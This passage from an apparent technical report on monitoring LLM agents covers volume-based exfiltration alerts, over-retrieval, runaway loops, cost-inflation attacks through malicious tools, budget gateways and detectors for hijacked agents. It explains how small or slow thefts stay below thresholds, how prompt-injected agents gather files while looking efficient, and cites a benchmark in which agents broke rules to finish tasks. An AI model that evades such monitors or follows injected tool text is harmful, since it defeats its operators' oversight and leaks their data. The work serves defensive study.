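The base rates of the other two causes also affect how to read an alert. Suppose 20 runaway loops and 60 over-retrieval sessions exceed the threshold on the same day. The monitor then raises about 281 alerts, of which 80 are faults worth fixing and one is a theft. Without further evidence, a flagged session in this example is 80 times as likely to be a loop or over-retrieval as an exfiltration. The threshold may therefore be quite useful for finding faults, even though it is a poor theft alarm.

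### How large a theft has to be

A threshold on total volume can't detect a theft that is small compared with the normal variation between sessions. Stealing a 40 KB file adds about 7 per cent to a 0.56 MB session, less than a fifth of what two extra model calls would add. Stealing a 20-character password adds less than 0.01 per cent. The 6.48 MB upload from the previous section is larger than any normal session in the example, so a threshold can detect it.

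If a thief uploads a file directly from disk, the session sends its normal volume plus the size of the file. The table shows how many of the 99 baseline sessions would exceed the 4.08 MB threshold if a file of each size were stolen.

| Size of theft | Sessions above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 40 KB | 1 of 99 |
| 1 MB | 1 of 99 |
| 2 MB | 3 of 99 |
| 3 MB | 18 of 99 |
| 3.6 MB | 59 of 99 |
| 4 MB | 99 of 99 |

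The detection rate of one half in the base-rate example therefore corresponds to thefts of roughly 3.5 MB, or about 17,500 customer records at 200 bytes each. A thief who took 5,000 records would almost always go unnoticed.

Measuring outbound volume separately makes small thefts much easier to detect. If an agent normally sends a 1 KB email, a 40 KB attachment increases its outbound volume about fortyfold. This works only for agents whose normal output is small and regular. If an agent emails reports of varying length, its normal outbound volume varies widely, and a 40 KB attachment may fall within that range. In either case, a stolen password is too small to detect by volume, so finding it requires checking the content or the recipient.

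### Slow leaks and cumulative windows

An attacker can stay below a session threshold by taking a little data in each session. Microsoft's product counters this by using a cumulative measure alongside its daily checks. The measure compares how much data a user has sent out over a period with the normal amount for users in the organisation over the past 30 days.

A steady leak is easier to detect over a longer window because the leaked volume adds up while normal variation partly cancels out. If daily totals are independent, the standard deviation of the total over w days grows with the square root of w, while the leaked volume grows with w. Suppose an agent's normal outbound volume averages 1 MB a day with a standard deviation of 0.3 MB, and an attacker takes five 40 KB files a day, or 0.2 MB. The table assumes bell-shaped totals and a threshold that 1 per cent of windows without theft exceed.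 It also includes a single theft of 2 MB for comparison.

| Window | Normal total | Threshold | Chance of detecting 0.2 MB a day | Chance of detecting one 2 MB theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 MB | 1.7 MB | 5% | Over 99% |
| Week | 7 MB | 8.8 MB | 29% | 58% |
| Month (30 days) | 30 MB | 33.8 MB | 91% | 13% |

The monthly window detects the slow leak well, but the attacker has taken 6 MB by the end of the window. It usually misses the single large theft, which the daily window detects almost every time, so an operator who wants to detect both needs both windows.

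Each extra window also creates false alerts. If a monitor checks all three windows every day, each with a 1 per cent false positive rate, up to 3 per cent of agents, or 15 out of 500, could raise a false alert on any given day. Rolling windows overlap, so one large but legitimate transfer stays in the monthly total for 30 days and can trigger an alert on each of those days. Microsoft (2024) told administrators that, to reduce this noise, its cumulative detection would stop scoring activity it had already detected.

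Long windows are also more sensitive to a stale baseline. If the agent's workload grows by 10 per cent, the daily total rises by 0.1 MB, a small part of the 0.7 MB between the average and the threshold. The monthly total rises by 3 MB, which uses up most of the 3.8 MB margin, and the monthly false positive rate rises from 1 per cent to about 31 per cent.

The order-statistic rule is hard to apply to long windows because it needs 99 separate windows. Weekly windows would take almost two years of data and monthly windows more than eight, and the agent will have changed many times in that period. An operator can instead pool monthly totals from many agents if their workloads are comparable, much as Microsoft compares each employee with colleagues. Another option is to assume a bell-shaped distribution, as the table does. This assumption is more reasonable for a monthly total than for a single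 session, because adding many days together reduces the skew, but it fails if busy days come in runs.

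## Experiments: agents that retrieve more than the task needs

A volume threshold can flag an agent that fetched far more data than usual, but it can't show whether the task needed it. Researchers can determine this in controlled tests because they know in advance what each task requires or can work it out afterwards.

### How retrieval becomes excessive

The simplest cause of over-retrieval with RAG is a high k, the number of passages each search returns. If an agent searches after each model call and each passage is 500 tokens long, k = 4 gives the 2,000-token results of the normal session described earlier. Raising k to 76 gives the 38,000-token results of the over-retrieval session.

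Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap so that a sentence at the boundary stays whole, but the repeated text adds volume without adding information. If each 500-token passage repeats the last 100 tokens of the one before, five consecutive passages contain 2,500 tokens but cover only 2,100 tokens of the source text.

How much extra data a missing filter adds depends on the tool. A metadata filter limits a search to, say, one customer or one year, and a permission filter limits it to documents the user may read. Without such a filter, a top-k search still returns k passages, so the byte count barely changes, but some passages may belong to other customers. A database query with no filter and no row limit returns the whole table, which can make up nearly all of the byte count.

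Some tools return a whole file or record when the agent needs only one field. An agent can also collect too much data through many small searches if it doesn't stop when it has enough or when the source has clearly failed.

### Searching for too long

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. In the standard set-up, the models could search up to ten times per question, and each search returned three 100-word passages from Wikipedia. To find the smallest number of searches that still gave a correct response, they removed searches from the end of the session and made the model respond with what remained. On average, the models had made 70.5 per cent more searches than that minimum.

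This figure covers only questions that the models got right, so it leaves out any waste in failed sessions. It also relies on hindsight, because the method counts a search as excess if the agent had already found the answer, even though the agent may reasonably have searched again to confirm it.

Searching raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. The weighted token count per correct response doubled, counting an input token as a quarter of an output token and each search as 500 output tokens. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches while the token count kept rising.

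Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages also made the cost per correct response 3.6 times as high, mainly because the models searched more. Answer accuracy fell by only about one point. A change to the document index can therefore cause a jump in volume even if nobody has changed the agent.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, examined why agents keep searching. They gave each agent a small set of documents, up to eight actions and questions that required combining two facts. In one condition, they made every search return a paragraph belonging to another question, so further searching was pointless. They asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful. The agents called these results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most went on searching. After five useless results in a row, five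 of the seven agents answered on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 such questions unprompted, but got 114 right when forced to answer at that point.

Telling the agents their budget did not fix this. When the researchers doubled the stated budget to 16 actions, the smaller models roughly doubled their tool calls on the failing source without answering more questions correctly. With the opening text and result sizes used earlier, going from 8 to 16 model calls would multiply model traffic by 3.3. A rule outside the model that forced an answer after five consecutive useless results worked better, raising average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The best cutoff depends on the source, because one that suits a dead search index may be too early for an index that recovers after six failures.

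In a log, this behaviour would appear as sessions that reach their limit while the results stay irrelevant. Without a limit, it can become a runaway loop. For example, Hou and colleagues found a web-search routine that adds every result to the context and ends only when the model makes no further search requests.

Agents can also search too little. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites a test called SeekBench in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 per cent of runs. *HiPRAG* (2025) describes a training method that cut the share of unnecessary searches from over 27 per cent to 2.3 per cent, but its agents still failed to search when they should have in at least 29 per cent of the cases assessed.

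These rates cannot be compared with the 70.5 per cent above. *Search Wisely* (2025), for example, counts a search as excessive if the model already knew the information, which depends on the model as much as on the task. *AutoSearch* (2026) criticises several earlier training methods for ignoring that the right number of searches depends on the question's difficulty and the model's ability. Search counts, like token counts, therefore need a separate baseline for each model and type of task.

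### Whole records and whole files

Excess data can also leave the organisation through a tool. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The file tool returns the full transaction record, and the agent sends the auditor the card number and security code as well. The paper calls this data over-exposure and defines it as

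D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the first tool returned, D_trans is what the agent passed on, D_nec is what the receiving tool needed for the task, and D_int is what the user intended to share. The backslash means "except for". Replacing D_trans with D_total gives a rough definition of over-retrieval. An agent that reads the full record but emails only the date and amount has over-retrieved without exposing anything.

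Lin and colleagues built a test environment from thousands of published agent tools and identified 608 chains in which one tool reads data and another sends it to a third party. They ran about five generated requests through each chain. In 347 chains (57 per cent), at least one request led the agent to send unnecessary data. The agent did so in 38 per cent of all requests, and 1,803 of the 2,756 fields it sent in those requests (65 per cent) were unnecessary. The 65 per cent excludes requests in which the agent sent no unnecessary data, so the share across all transmissions would be lower. Because the researchers generated the requests to trigger these chains, the figures are not estimates of how often agents send unnecessary data in everyday use.

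A group of language models voted on whether each field was necessary. In a manual check of 400 affected requests, 97 per cent of the fields the group flagged as unnecessary were correctly flagged. Single models were right roughly 78 to 82 per cent of the time in the one scenario where the researchers compared them. Operators who use a model to judge over-retrieval should therefore check its results by hand before relying on them.

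Over-exposure complicates the diagnosis because it raises outbound volume, which over-retrieval otherwise doesn't do. A few extra fields add little, but an agent that attaches a whole table could appear to be exfiltrating data. The recipient helps distinguish over-exposure from exfiltration. In the auditor example, the user supplied the address, and nobody intended to send the card number.

Coding agents also read more than they need when they open files. *ContextBench* (2026) measures this on 1,136 programming tasks for which experienced developers marked the code needed for the fix. The paper checks that the marked code is sufficient by giving it to GPT-5 without the rest of the project and looking for at least one working fix in five attempts. It then tests four models from 2025 on 500 of the tasks. The two columns of line counts below are estimates from the reported averages. The second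 applies the formula for cumulative input, assuming one retrieval per model call and no shortening of the context.

| Model | Selected lines that were needed | Repeated reading | Lines retrieved | Lines sent to the model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 49% | 700 | 2,400 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 71% | 430 | 3,300 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 56% | 200 | 850 | 36% |
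| Devstral 2 | 49% | 67% | 270 | 3,100 | 40% |

The first column covers the code that each agent named as relevant before submitting its fix, which may not be all the code it opened. By this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least wasteful, but it also solved the fewest tasks. It selected only 31 per cent of the needed lines, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5. Some of the extra reading was probably necessary to find the right code.

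GPT-5 retrieved the most lines, in about six large steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Devstral 2 retrieved far fewer, but they took about 14 and 22 steps and would therefore have sent the model more text in total. Ranking agents by model traffic would misidentify the one that retrieves most.

Even expert marking leaves some doubt about what a task needs. *VulContextBench* (2026) applies a similar method to 111 security flaws. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0 per cent of attempts when given only the code change that introduced it, and in 75.1 per cent when also given the marked context. The context helped, but the test doesn't establish that every marked line was necessary or that all other code was useless.

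### Measures for a log

Operators don't have expert markings for everyday tasks, but they can still look for signs of over-retrieval if their logs include the retrieved text, or at least each passage's identifier, size and relevance score.

The **share used** is the number of retrieved tokens that the answer draws on, divided by all retrieved tokens. If the agent cites its sources, an operator can approximate this share by counting the cited passages. However, unused text may still have been necessary. An agent that checks 10,000 invoices and correctly reports that none is missing may cite none of them. Agents also overlook text they need. In *ContextBench*, they omitted from their final selection 18 to 44 per cent of the needed code they had opened.

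**Duplicate share.** *ContextBench* calculates what fraction of each retrieval the agent had already seen, then averages this over the session:

R = 1/(T − 1) · Σ |C_t ∩ (C_1 ∪ … ∪ C_{t−1})| / |C_t|, for t = 2 to T

where C_t is the set of items retrieved at step t and T is the number of steps. An agent that keeps receiving the same result scores 1, and one that reads only new files scores 0. The measure is therefore better at separating loops from over-retrieval than at finding unnecessary data. Even for loops it can mislead, because an agent may reread a file after editing it or after compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated itself the most in the table above and solved the most tasks.

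Search software usually scores each passage by its similarity to the query, and the score at the cut-off can suggest whether an agent retrieved too much. If the fourth passage scores 0.79 and the seventy-sixth 0.31, most of the later passages are probably irrelevant. Scores from different search systems are not comparable, and a low-scoring passage may contain the one exception that matters. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that a simple count of words shared by the question and the result guided the stopping rule about as well as the agent's own judgment. But the useless results in that test came from unrelated questions. When the researchers used pages on the right topic with the supporting facts removed, some models recognised only 76 per cent of them as useless, and a word count would probably work less well too.

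The **ratio of records returned to records requested** is 300 if a customer asks about two payments and the query returns 600. The number requested has to come from the user's message. If it came from the query, an unfiltered query that returned the whole table would have a ratio of 1. Many user requests, such as "why did sales fall?", don't specify a number of records.

The table shows how these measures would typically behave in four large sessions.

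| Measure | k set too high | Audit of every invoice | Hijacked agent gathering files | Loop repeating one query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share used | Low | Often low | Low | Low |
| Duplicate share | Usually low | Low | Low | High |
| Score at the cut-off | Low | Varies | Often high | Normal |
| Records returned per record requested | High | About 1 | High | High if repeats count |

An operator who looks only at the share of retrieved data that was used could mistake the audit for over-retrieval, but the user's request explains the volume. The hijacked agent is harder to recognise because its search looks efficient. If it follows a hidden instruction to find every salary file, the files match its query well and score highly. But the query doesn't match what the user asked for, so an operator should read the queries before treating the session as a harmless fault.

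### Changing the retrieval settings

An operator can test for over-retrieval by reducing the amount that each search returns. For an agent that makes ten model calls, with 5,000 tokens of opening text and 500-token passages, the total is 50,000 + 22,500k tokens:

| Passages per search (k) | Tokens per result | Volume over ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.56 MB |
| 8 | 4,000 | 0.92 MB |
| 20 | 10,000 | 2.00 MB |
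| 76 | 38,000 | 7.04 MB |

If an excessive k caused the jump, lowering it from 76 back to 4 should return the session to 0.56 MB. Calls should become smaller from the second one onwards, while their number stays about the same and the answer remains correct. This pattern would be fairly strong evidence because the other causes would produce different results. The 40-call loop from earlier already has k = 4. Halving k to 2 would cut the volume from 7.04 to 3.92 MB, but the agent would still make 40 calls, and a normal session at that setting sends only 0.38 MB. In the session with the 6.48 MB upload, halving k to 2 would leave 6.86 MB. A partial drop in volume is therefore weak evidence that k was the cause, so the operator has to compare the result with a baseline for the new setting.

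A single return to normal could also be a coincidence, since the session after an unusual one is often ordinary. A better test is to run the same task several times under both settings, on a copy of the data and with the sending tools disabled. If the jump appears only under the old setting, that setting is very likely part of the cause. The test can't rule out an attack, because a hijacked agent that gathers files through the same search tool would also retrieve less with a smaller k. Similarly, capping the length of tool results would shorten the padded results a malicious tool returns in the attack Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe.

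Cutting retrieval too far can increase traffic. If an agent with k = 2 no longer finds what it needs and makes 20 calls instead of 10, it sends 1.16 MB, twice the normal amount. Cutting too far can also reduce accuracy. *MetaRAG* (2026) compares two versions of a search agent, one penalised in training only for searching too much and the other only for searching too little. The first made 1.33 searches per question and answered 41.3 per cent correctly, while the second made 2.56 and answered 42.4 per cent correctly. Whether nearly 50 per cent fewer searches justifies losing about one percentage point of accuracy depends on what the agent is for.

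## Experiments and code analysis: loops and inflated consumption

An investigator can recognise a runaway loop by checking whether the repeated calls brought the agent closer to finishing, without knowing exactly which data the task required. Some researchers look for loops in agents' source code before it runs. Others run agents under attacks that inflate their consumption and measure what different limits prevent.

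### Searching code for missing limits

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to search source code for the paths without an effective limit described earlier, which they call infinite agentic loops.

IAL-Scan first turns a project into a graph of its loops, model calls, tool calls and updates to the history. The graph includes links hidden inside frameworks, the libraries of ready-made agent code that developers usually use to build agents. The developer registers a tool, and the framework controls when the tool runs and when the agent returns to the model, so a plain text search would miss many of the loops.

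IAL-Scan then finds cycles in the graph and checks what decides whether each one continues. If an exit depends on the model's reply, a tool's result or an error, IAL-Scan doesn't count it as a limit, because the cycle may never reach it. A turn limit, timeout or budget counts only if it covers the whole cycle. For example, a developer might limit a writing agent to ten turns and have a second agent review each draft and send it back. The limit ends each round of writing, but the two agents can still exchange drafts forever.

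Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 public Python projects that use any of eight frameworks. Its graph analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model then narrowed these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In all six false reports, the code had a limit that IAL-Scan failed to recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

The most common fault was a retry without a limit, with 17 cases. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between several agents with no maximum number of turns. The planning program LiteRAG, for example, retries until the model returns a plan it can read and accept, so it would keep running if the model kept formatting its reply badly. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns nothing usable, the code adds a short message asking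 for a real answer and tries again.

Loops of this kind may send less data than the examples so far suggest. Hou and colleagues found a growing history in only 19 of the 68 cases. If a program retries with the same text each time, the growth formula has no quadratic term. Forty attempts with a 5,000-token prompt send 0.8 MB, only 43 per cent more than the earlier normal ten-call session. Reaching the runaway loop's 7.04 MB would take 352 attempts. Counting model calls would therefore reveal such a loop much sooner than measuring volume.

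The 47 affected projects make up 0.7 per cent of the sample, but this isn't the share of agents that get stuck, because IAL-Scan reads code without running it. One path with no limit may run thousands of times a day and end properly because the model nearly always returns a valid plan, while another may belong to a project that nobody uses. Measuring how often agents loop in operation would require counting sessions and how many of them looped. The sample also excludes private code and other programming languages.

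IAL-Scan also misses some loops of the kind it is designed to find. Hou and colleagues had a coding agent and a standalone language model search the 264 projects that contained candidates. These flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and reviewers confirmed 7 as loops. If those were the only loops it missed, IAL-Scan found 68 of 75, or 91 per cent. But the comparison left out the 6,285 projects in which the graph analysis had found no candidates, so nobody knows how many loops IAL-Scan missed there.

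### Attacks that keep an agent busy

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues measured loops in running agents. They gave agents built on six model families access to a malicious tool and recorded 243 sessions, including some normal ones for comparison. In one example, an agent searches for a report and the tool returns padded text reporting 200 partial matches, with advice to continue on page 2. The agent then requests that page.

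The researchers tried six versions of the attack. The table gives the cost at list prices for the sessions they could price, including a few from outside the main set.

| Attack | What the tool returns | Mean cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary results | $0.01 | $0.03 | 0 of 9 |
| Direct | Filler and a request for another call | $1.43 | $3.40 | 14 of 16 |
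| Changing format | Filler that varies in form and length | $1.18 | $2.99 | 12 of 14 |
| Several tools | Filler that refers the agent to another tool | $0.48 | $1.07 | 2 of 3 |
| Delayed | Small results first, large ones later | $0.53 | $0.72 | 17 of 19 |
| Long answers | Requests for lengthy writing | $0.29 | $0.81 | 1 of 3 |
| Adaptive | Results that grow while the agent continues | $0.34 | $1.37 | 5 of 14 |

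In the most extreme session, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as in its first call. The ratio is this high partly because the researchers started each session with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. The dollar figures measure the damage better, though for two of the attacks they cover only three sessions each.

Much of the difference between models came from how long they kept running. Llama 3.3 70B ended all nine direct attacks within two turns, and its total input averaged 23 times that of the first call. Under the delayed attack, which gave it less reason to stop early, the average was 386 times the first call's input. When Zhang and colleagues cut recorded sessions short after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected groups of models shrank from a factor of 4 to about 1.5.

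Comparing attacks with normal sessions of the same length is more useful for diagnosis. In a smaller test with two providers, both the malicious and normal sessions completed a task with four tool calls. The attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the normal sessions, so some were cheaper. An attack that keeps to a normal number of calls may therefore not show up in the bill, and an investigator would have to read the tool's results to find it.

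SC Media reports that Forcepoint, a security company, has demonstrated a similar attack on a simulated research agent. The agent consulted a poisoned source that kept suggesting further topics. Without limits, it made 500 tool calls and spent $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics and an automatic stop, it made one call and spent $0.02.

These results largely follow from the settings Forcepoint chose. It capped the unprotected run at 500 calls, priced each call at two cents, and used a simulated lookup instead of a real website. The company said it had not yet seen this attack in practice. The comparison also doesn't show whether the protected agent could still research a legitimate source with many subtopics, which is the harder test for any limit.

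SC Media also quotes an estimate from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, that the cost per turn in a long session rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the hundredth turn. If the increase is steady, the whole session costs about $25, although no single request costs more than $0.50. A limit on individual requests would not catch this, so an operator also needs a limit on the whole session.

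### What limits do to normal work

Zhang and colleagues tested limits on the size of the input, its growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The program around the model checks these limits before each call. When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the combined limits stopped all of them under strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

The growth limit was the first limit to trigger in 40 of the 41 attacks. At the moderate setting, it stops a session if the input grows between calls by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call. Only 2 of 1,050 normal sessions triggered it, but the normal sessions were short, averaging about three turns.

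This rule detects large results rather than repetition. It would stop the earlier over-retrieval session, with its 38,000-token results, at the second call. It would never trigger on the runaway loop, which grows by exactly 2,000 tokens per call, but it would trigger on an agent that opened one legitimate 15,000-token document.

A limit on the number of calls catches small, repeated steps, but it can also stop useful work. In one test, the moderate setting allowed five tool-using turns in a row and interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule to restrict long runs of calls only when the context was also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, but the separate $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven.

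They therefore tried a budget that increases with progress. A trusted program outside the agent checked ten milestones in each task and raised the limit from $0.10 to $0.13 after seven and to $0.16 after all ten. With this budget, an agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from checking progress, because the agent could also spend up to 60 per cent more. A fixed limit of $0.16 would have been a fairer comparison. The order of the runs may have mattered too. Under the fixed limit, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that limit was tested first and 9 of 12 when it was tested second, possibly because the provider had cached some of the text by then.

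Zhang and colleagues also searched 3,830 public code repositories of tool servers and related software that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71 contained code resembling any of the four limits. This is weak evidence about how many agents run without limits, because the best place for the limits is the program around the model, and a tool server can lack them even if that program has all four.

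### Budgets for each part of a task

*Bounded Autonomy*, by Chen and colleagues, combines token budgets with a direct check for repetition. A trusted program divides the task into fixed subtasks and uses a variant of the order-statistic rule to set a budget for each, based on normal runs. The agent receives each budget only once, so it can't get more tokens by retrying, restarting or changing its plan.

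Before each model call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest reply the model is allowed to give. Suppose a subtask has 30,000 tokens left, the next input is 20,000 and the reply limit is 16,000. The gateway blocks the call because it could use 36,000 tokens, even if the actual reply would have been only 200. If the budget covers the call, the gateway returns any unused tokens afterwards. An ordinary spending alert can't prevent an oversized call because it adds up usage only after the call has run.

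The gateway also compares recent calls. If their inputs and results keep repeating and trusted business records show no change, the gateway stops the subtask. The trusted program may then resume it from its last verified state, using a shared reserve. The reserve holds 10 per cent of the session's total budget and allows at most three attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service. The table shows average tokens per task with Qwen3.8-Flash at the strongest level of each attack. The unprotected agent followed the same list of subtasks but had no budgets, gateway or recovery reserve.

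| Attack | Tokens, unprotected | Tokens, protected | Effect of protection on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | No change (76%) |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Up to four 128 KiB messages added to the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower (57% to 43%) |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher (43% to 48%) |

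The protection saved the most tokens against the oversized result, which resembles over-retrieval more than a loop. Across four padding sizes from 64 to 512 KiB, the protected agent used 201,400 to 219,300 tokens, while the unprotected agent's use more than tripled.

The false timeouts increased the unprotected agent's token use by only 22 per cent but cut its success rate from 76 to 43 per cent. An operator who monitored volume alone would probably miss this attack, whereas a count of errors or unfinished tasks would reveal it. The test stopped producing errors after the fourth, so it doesn't measure how many tokens an agent would use during a lasting outage.

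The results for the added messages are hard to interpret. Four messages of 128 KiB contain about 131,000 tokens at four bytes per token, yet they increased average use by only 95,300 tokens. Either many tasks received fewer than four messages, or the text did not stay in the context for long. Either way, the test may understate how much persistent filler can increase token use.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protection again saved the most tokens against the oversized result, cutting use from about 720,000 to 186,000. But at the highest level of each of the three attacks, the protected agent completed fewer tasks than the unprotected one, so the improvement in task completion under false timeouts held for only one of the two models.

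Recovery contributed much of the remaining task success. The protected Qwen agent completed 55 to 64 per cent of tasks with the reserve and 21 to 31 per cent without it, depending on the attack. A budget that ends the session would have controlled the bill but left most tasks unfinished. The method needs subtasks defined in advance and trusted records of what has changed, which are available for refunds and bookings but usually not for open-ended research.

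### When persistence looks like a loop

An agent can also use far more tokens because someone told it to keep trying. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks in simulated organisations. In the persistence condition, the agent had instructions not to stop until the work was fully done. If it stopped early, the program sent it back to work, up to six times. In a third condition, the agent received only a line identifying an automated notice, with no instruction to continue.

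| Median per run | Model calls | Tool calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persistence | 18 | 22 | 255,000 |
| Automated notice only | 25 | 24 | 414,000 |
| Persistence | 40 | 41 | 934,000 |

Telling the agent to persist multiplied the median input by 3.7, with no attack, new tool or change to the documents. The increase ranged from 2.2 times for Gemma 4 26B to 6.0 times for Qwen 3.8 27B. The old baseline is therefore likely to raise false alerts after an operator adds a sentence such as "don't stop until it's fully done".

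These figures don't show that the extra work was useful. Lee and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent could fully meet the goal only by breaking a rule, and the right response was to do part of the work and report the obstacle. GLM 5.3 broke the rule in at most 1 per cent of runs with persistence, yet its median input rose from 376,000 to 2.1 million tokens. Nearly all of its runs therefore ended without fully meeting the goal. These were not runaway loops, because the reminders were limited to six, but an operator would probably still want to know about them.

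### Testing for progress

An operator can tell a loop from useful persistence using the records that Chen and colleagues' gateway compares, but not using token counts. The operator checks whether, over a set number of recent calls, the agent repeated the same arguments (the inputs it gives a tool), received the same results and produced no verified change of state. If all three are true, the agent is probably in a loop.

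Each sign is weak on its own. A coding agent repeats its arguments when it reruns a test after an edit. An agent that checks forty invoices may receive the answer "paid" for each one. A research agent may finish its task without changing any record because it only needs to read.

The combined test can find a loop well before the volume becomes unusual. Suppose the agent in the earlier illustration gets stuck after ten calls and the operator allows three repeats. The session then ends after 13 calls and 0.88 MB. The 4.08 MB volume threshold would not flag it until the 31st call.

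To detect repeated calls, software has to ignore details that change every time, such as timestamps and request numbers, or no two calls will match. It can then find exact repeats by comparing hashes of the remaining text. A hash is a short code computed from a text, identical for identical texts and almost always different for different ones. Operators can log only the hashes, without storing customers' data.

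The test still gives the wrong answer in several common situations:

| Session | Arguments | Results | Verified state | Test result | Actually a loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one payment query | Same | Same | Unchanged | Loop | Yes |
| Waiting for a report to finish | Same | Same | Unchanged | Loop | No |
| Reading a long customer list | New page number | New | Unchanged | No loop | No |
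| Following a malicious tool's endless pages | New page number | New filler | Unchanged | No loop | Yes |
| Rewording a failed search | Slightly different | Similar | Unchanged | No loop | Yes |
| Resending an email after a false error | Same | Same | Changed | No loop | Yes |

An agent polling an outside job looks exactly like one stuck in a loop until the job finishes. The operator can exempt known status checks from loop detection and give them a time limit instead. Having ordinary software do the waiting and call the model only when the result is ready usually uses even fewer tokens.

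Pagination, in which a tool returns a long list one page at a time, causes the opposite error. Legitimate and malicious pages both have new arguments and new text, so the test flags neither. IAL-Scan doesn't help because it deliberately filters out pagination loops. Counting new records is better than comparing text, but a malicious tool can invent records. Milestones like those Zhang and colleagues used are harder to fake because a trusted program checks them independently. Without such a check, the operator can limit the number of pages.

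Detecting near-duplicate calls requires a looser comparison. For example, software could treat two searches as the same if 90 per cent of the passages they return are the same, whatever the wording of the searches. This would catch more loops, but it would also flag more agents that are sensibly refining a query. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their check stopped normal work, so an operator should test any such rule on normal sessions first.

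In the email example, each copy changes the recipient's mailbox, but only the first contributes to the task. The check should therefore test whether the agent has met another of the task's requirements, not just whether the state has changed. Resending the email also increases outbound volume and could look like exfiltration, though the log would show the same message going to the same person each time.

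Finally, the test has to cover model calls as well as tool calls. LiteRAG's retry loop calls only the model, so a monitor that compares only tool calls would miss it.

To find out who caused the loop, the investigator has to look at what prompted each new call, because even a correct result doesn't show this. In Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the trigger was text in a tool's result. In the NVIDIA assistant, it was a message that the developer's own code added, and in *Unfinished-Bench* it was often a reminder from the program running the agent.

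## Experiments: detecting hijacked and exfiltrating agents

An investigator can read one session to find out what prompted each call, but an organisation with thousands of sessions a day needs software to choose which ones to read. Researchers have built detectors that score an agent's tool-call record, which contains the tools it called, the inputs it gave them and the results it received. Most of these detectors look for hijacked agents, which follow an attacker's instructions, often after a prompt injection. A hijacked agent may steal data, but it may also delete files or give a false answer, so a detector's overall error rate doesn't show how well it finds exfiltration.

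Many of these studies report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An operator also has to choose the score above which a session triggers an alert, and that choice determines the false positive rate and the share of attacks detected.

### Metadata and content

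*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that use only metadata with detectors that use the text of each call. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks involving calendars, files, databases and similar tools. It contains 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which an attacker altered the tools' inputs, their results or both.

For each call, the metadata consisted of the tool's name, a hash of its inputs and the length of its result. The content version used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the inputs and results. With the same neural network, metadata gave an AUROC of 0.640 and content 0.917. The content version detected 77 per cent of attacks and flagged 11 per cent of normal sessions. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975 on the same embeddings.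 It detected 93 per cent of attacks and flagged 7 per cent of normal sessions. In the earlier example of 20,000 sessions a day, 7 per cent would still mean about 1,400 false alerts.

How a researcher splits the data can affect a detector's score as much as what the detector sees. Zavrak kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. When a random split let the same tasks appear in both, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because the detector could learn which combinations of tools belonged to which task. For content, a similar comparison gave 0.891 with separate tasks and 0.992 with shared ones. An operator who tests a detector on the tasks it learned from may greatly overestimate how well it will perform on new ones.

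The weak result for metadata doesn't show whether outbound volume would reveal a large upload, because Zavrak's metadata included no timing, call count or measure of outbound bytes. It also capped the length of each result at 10,000 characters. In the earlier over-retrieval session, each result was about 152,000 characters long instead of the normal 8,000, but this detector would record only 10,000. It summarises the calls by their average and maximum, so forty identical calls look much like ten. Most of the attacks changed the text of the calls without changing which tools the agent used, so the experiment does show that tool names and capped lengths are poor evidence of altered text.

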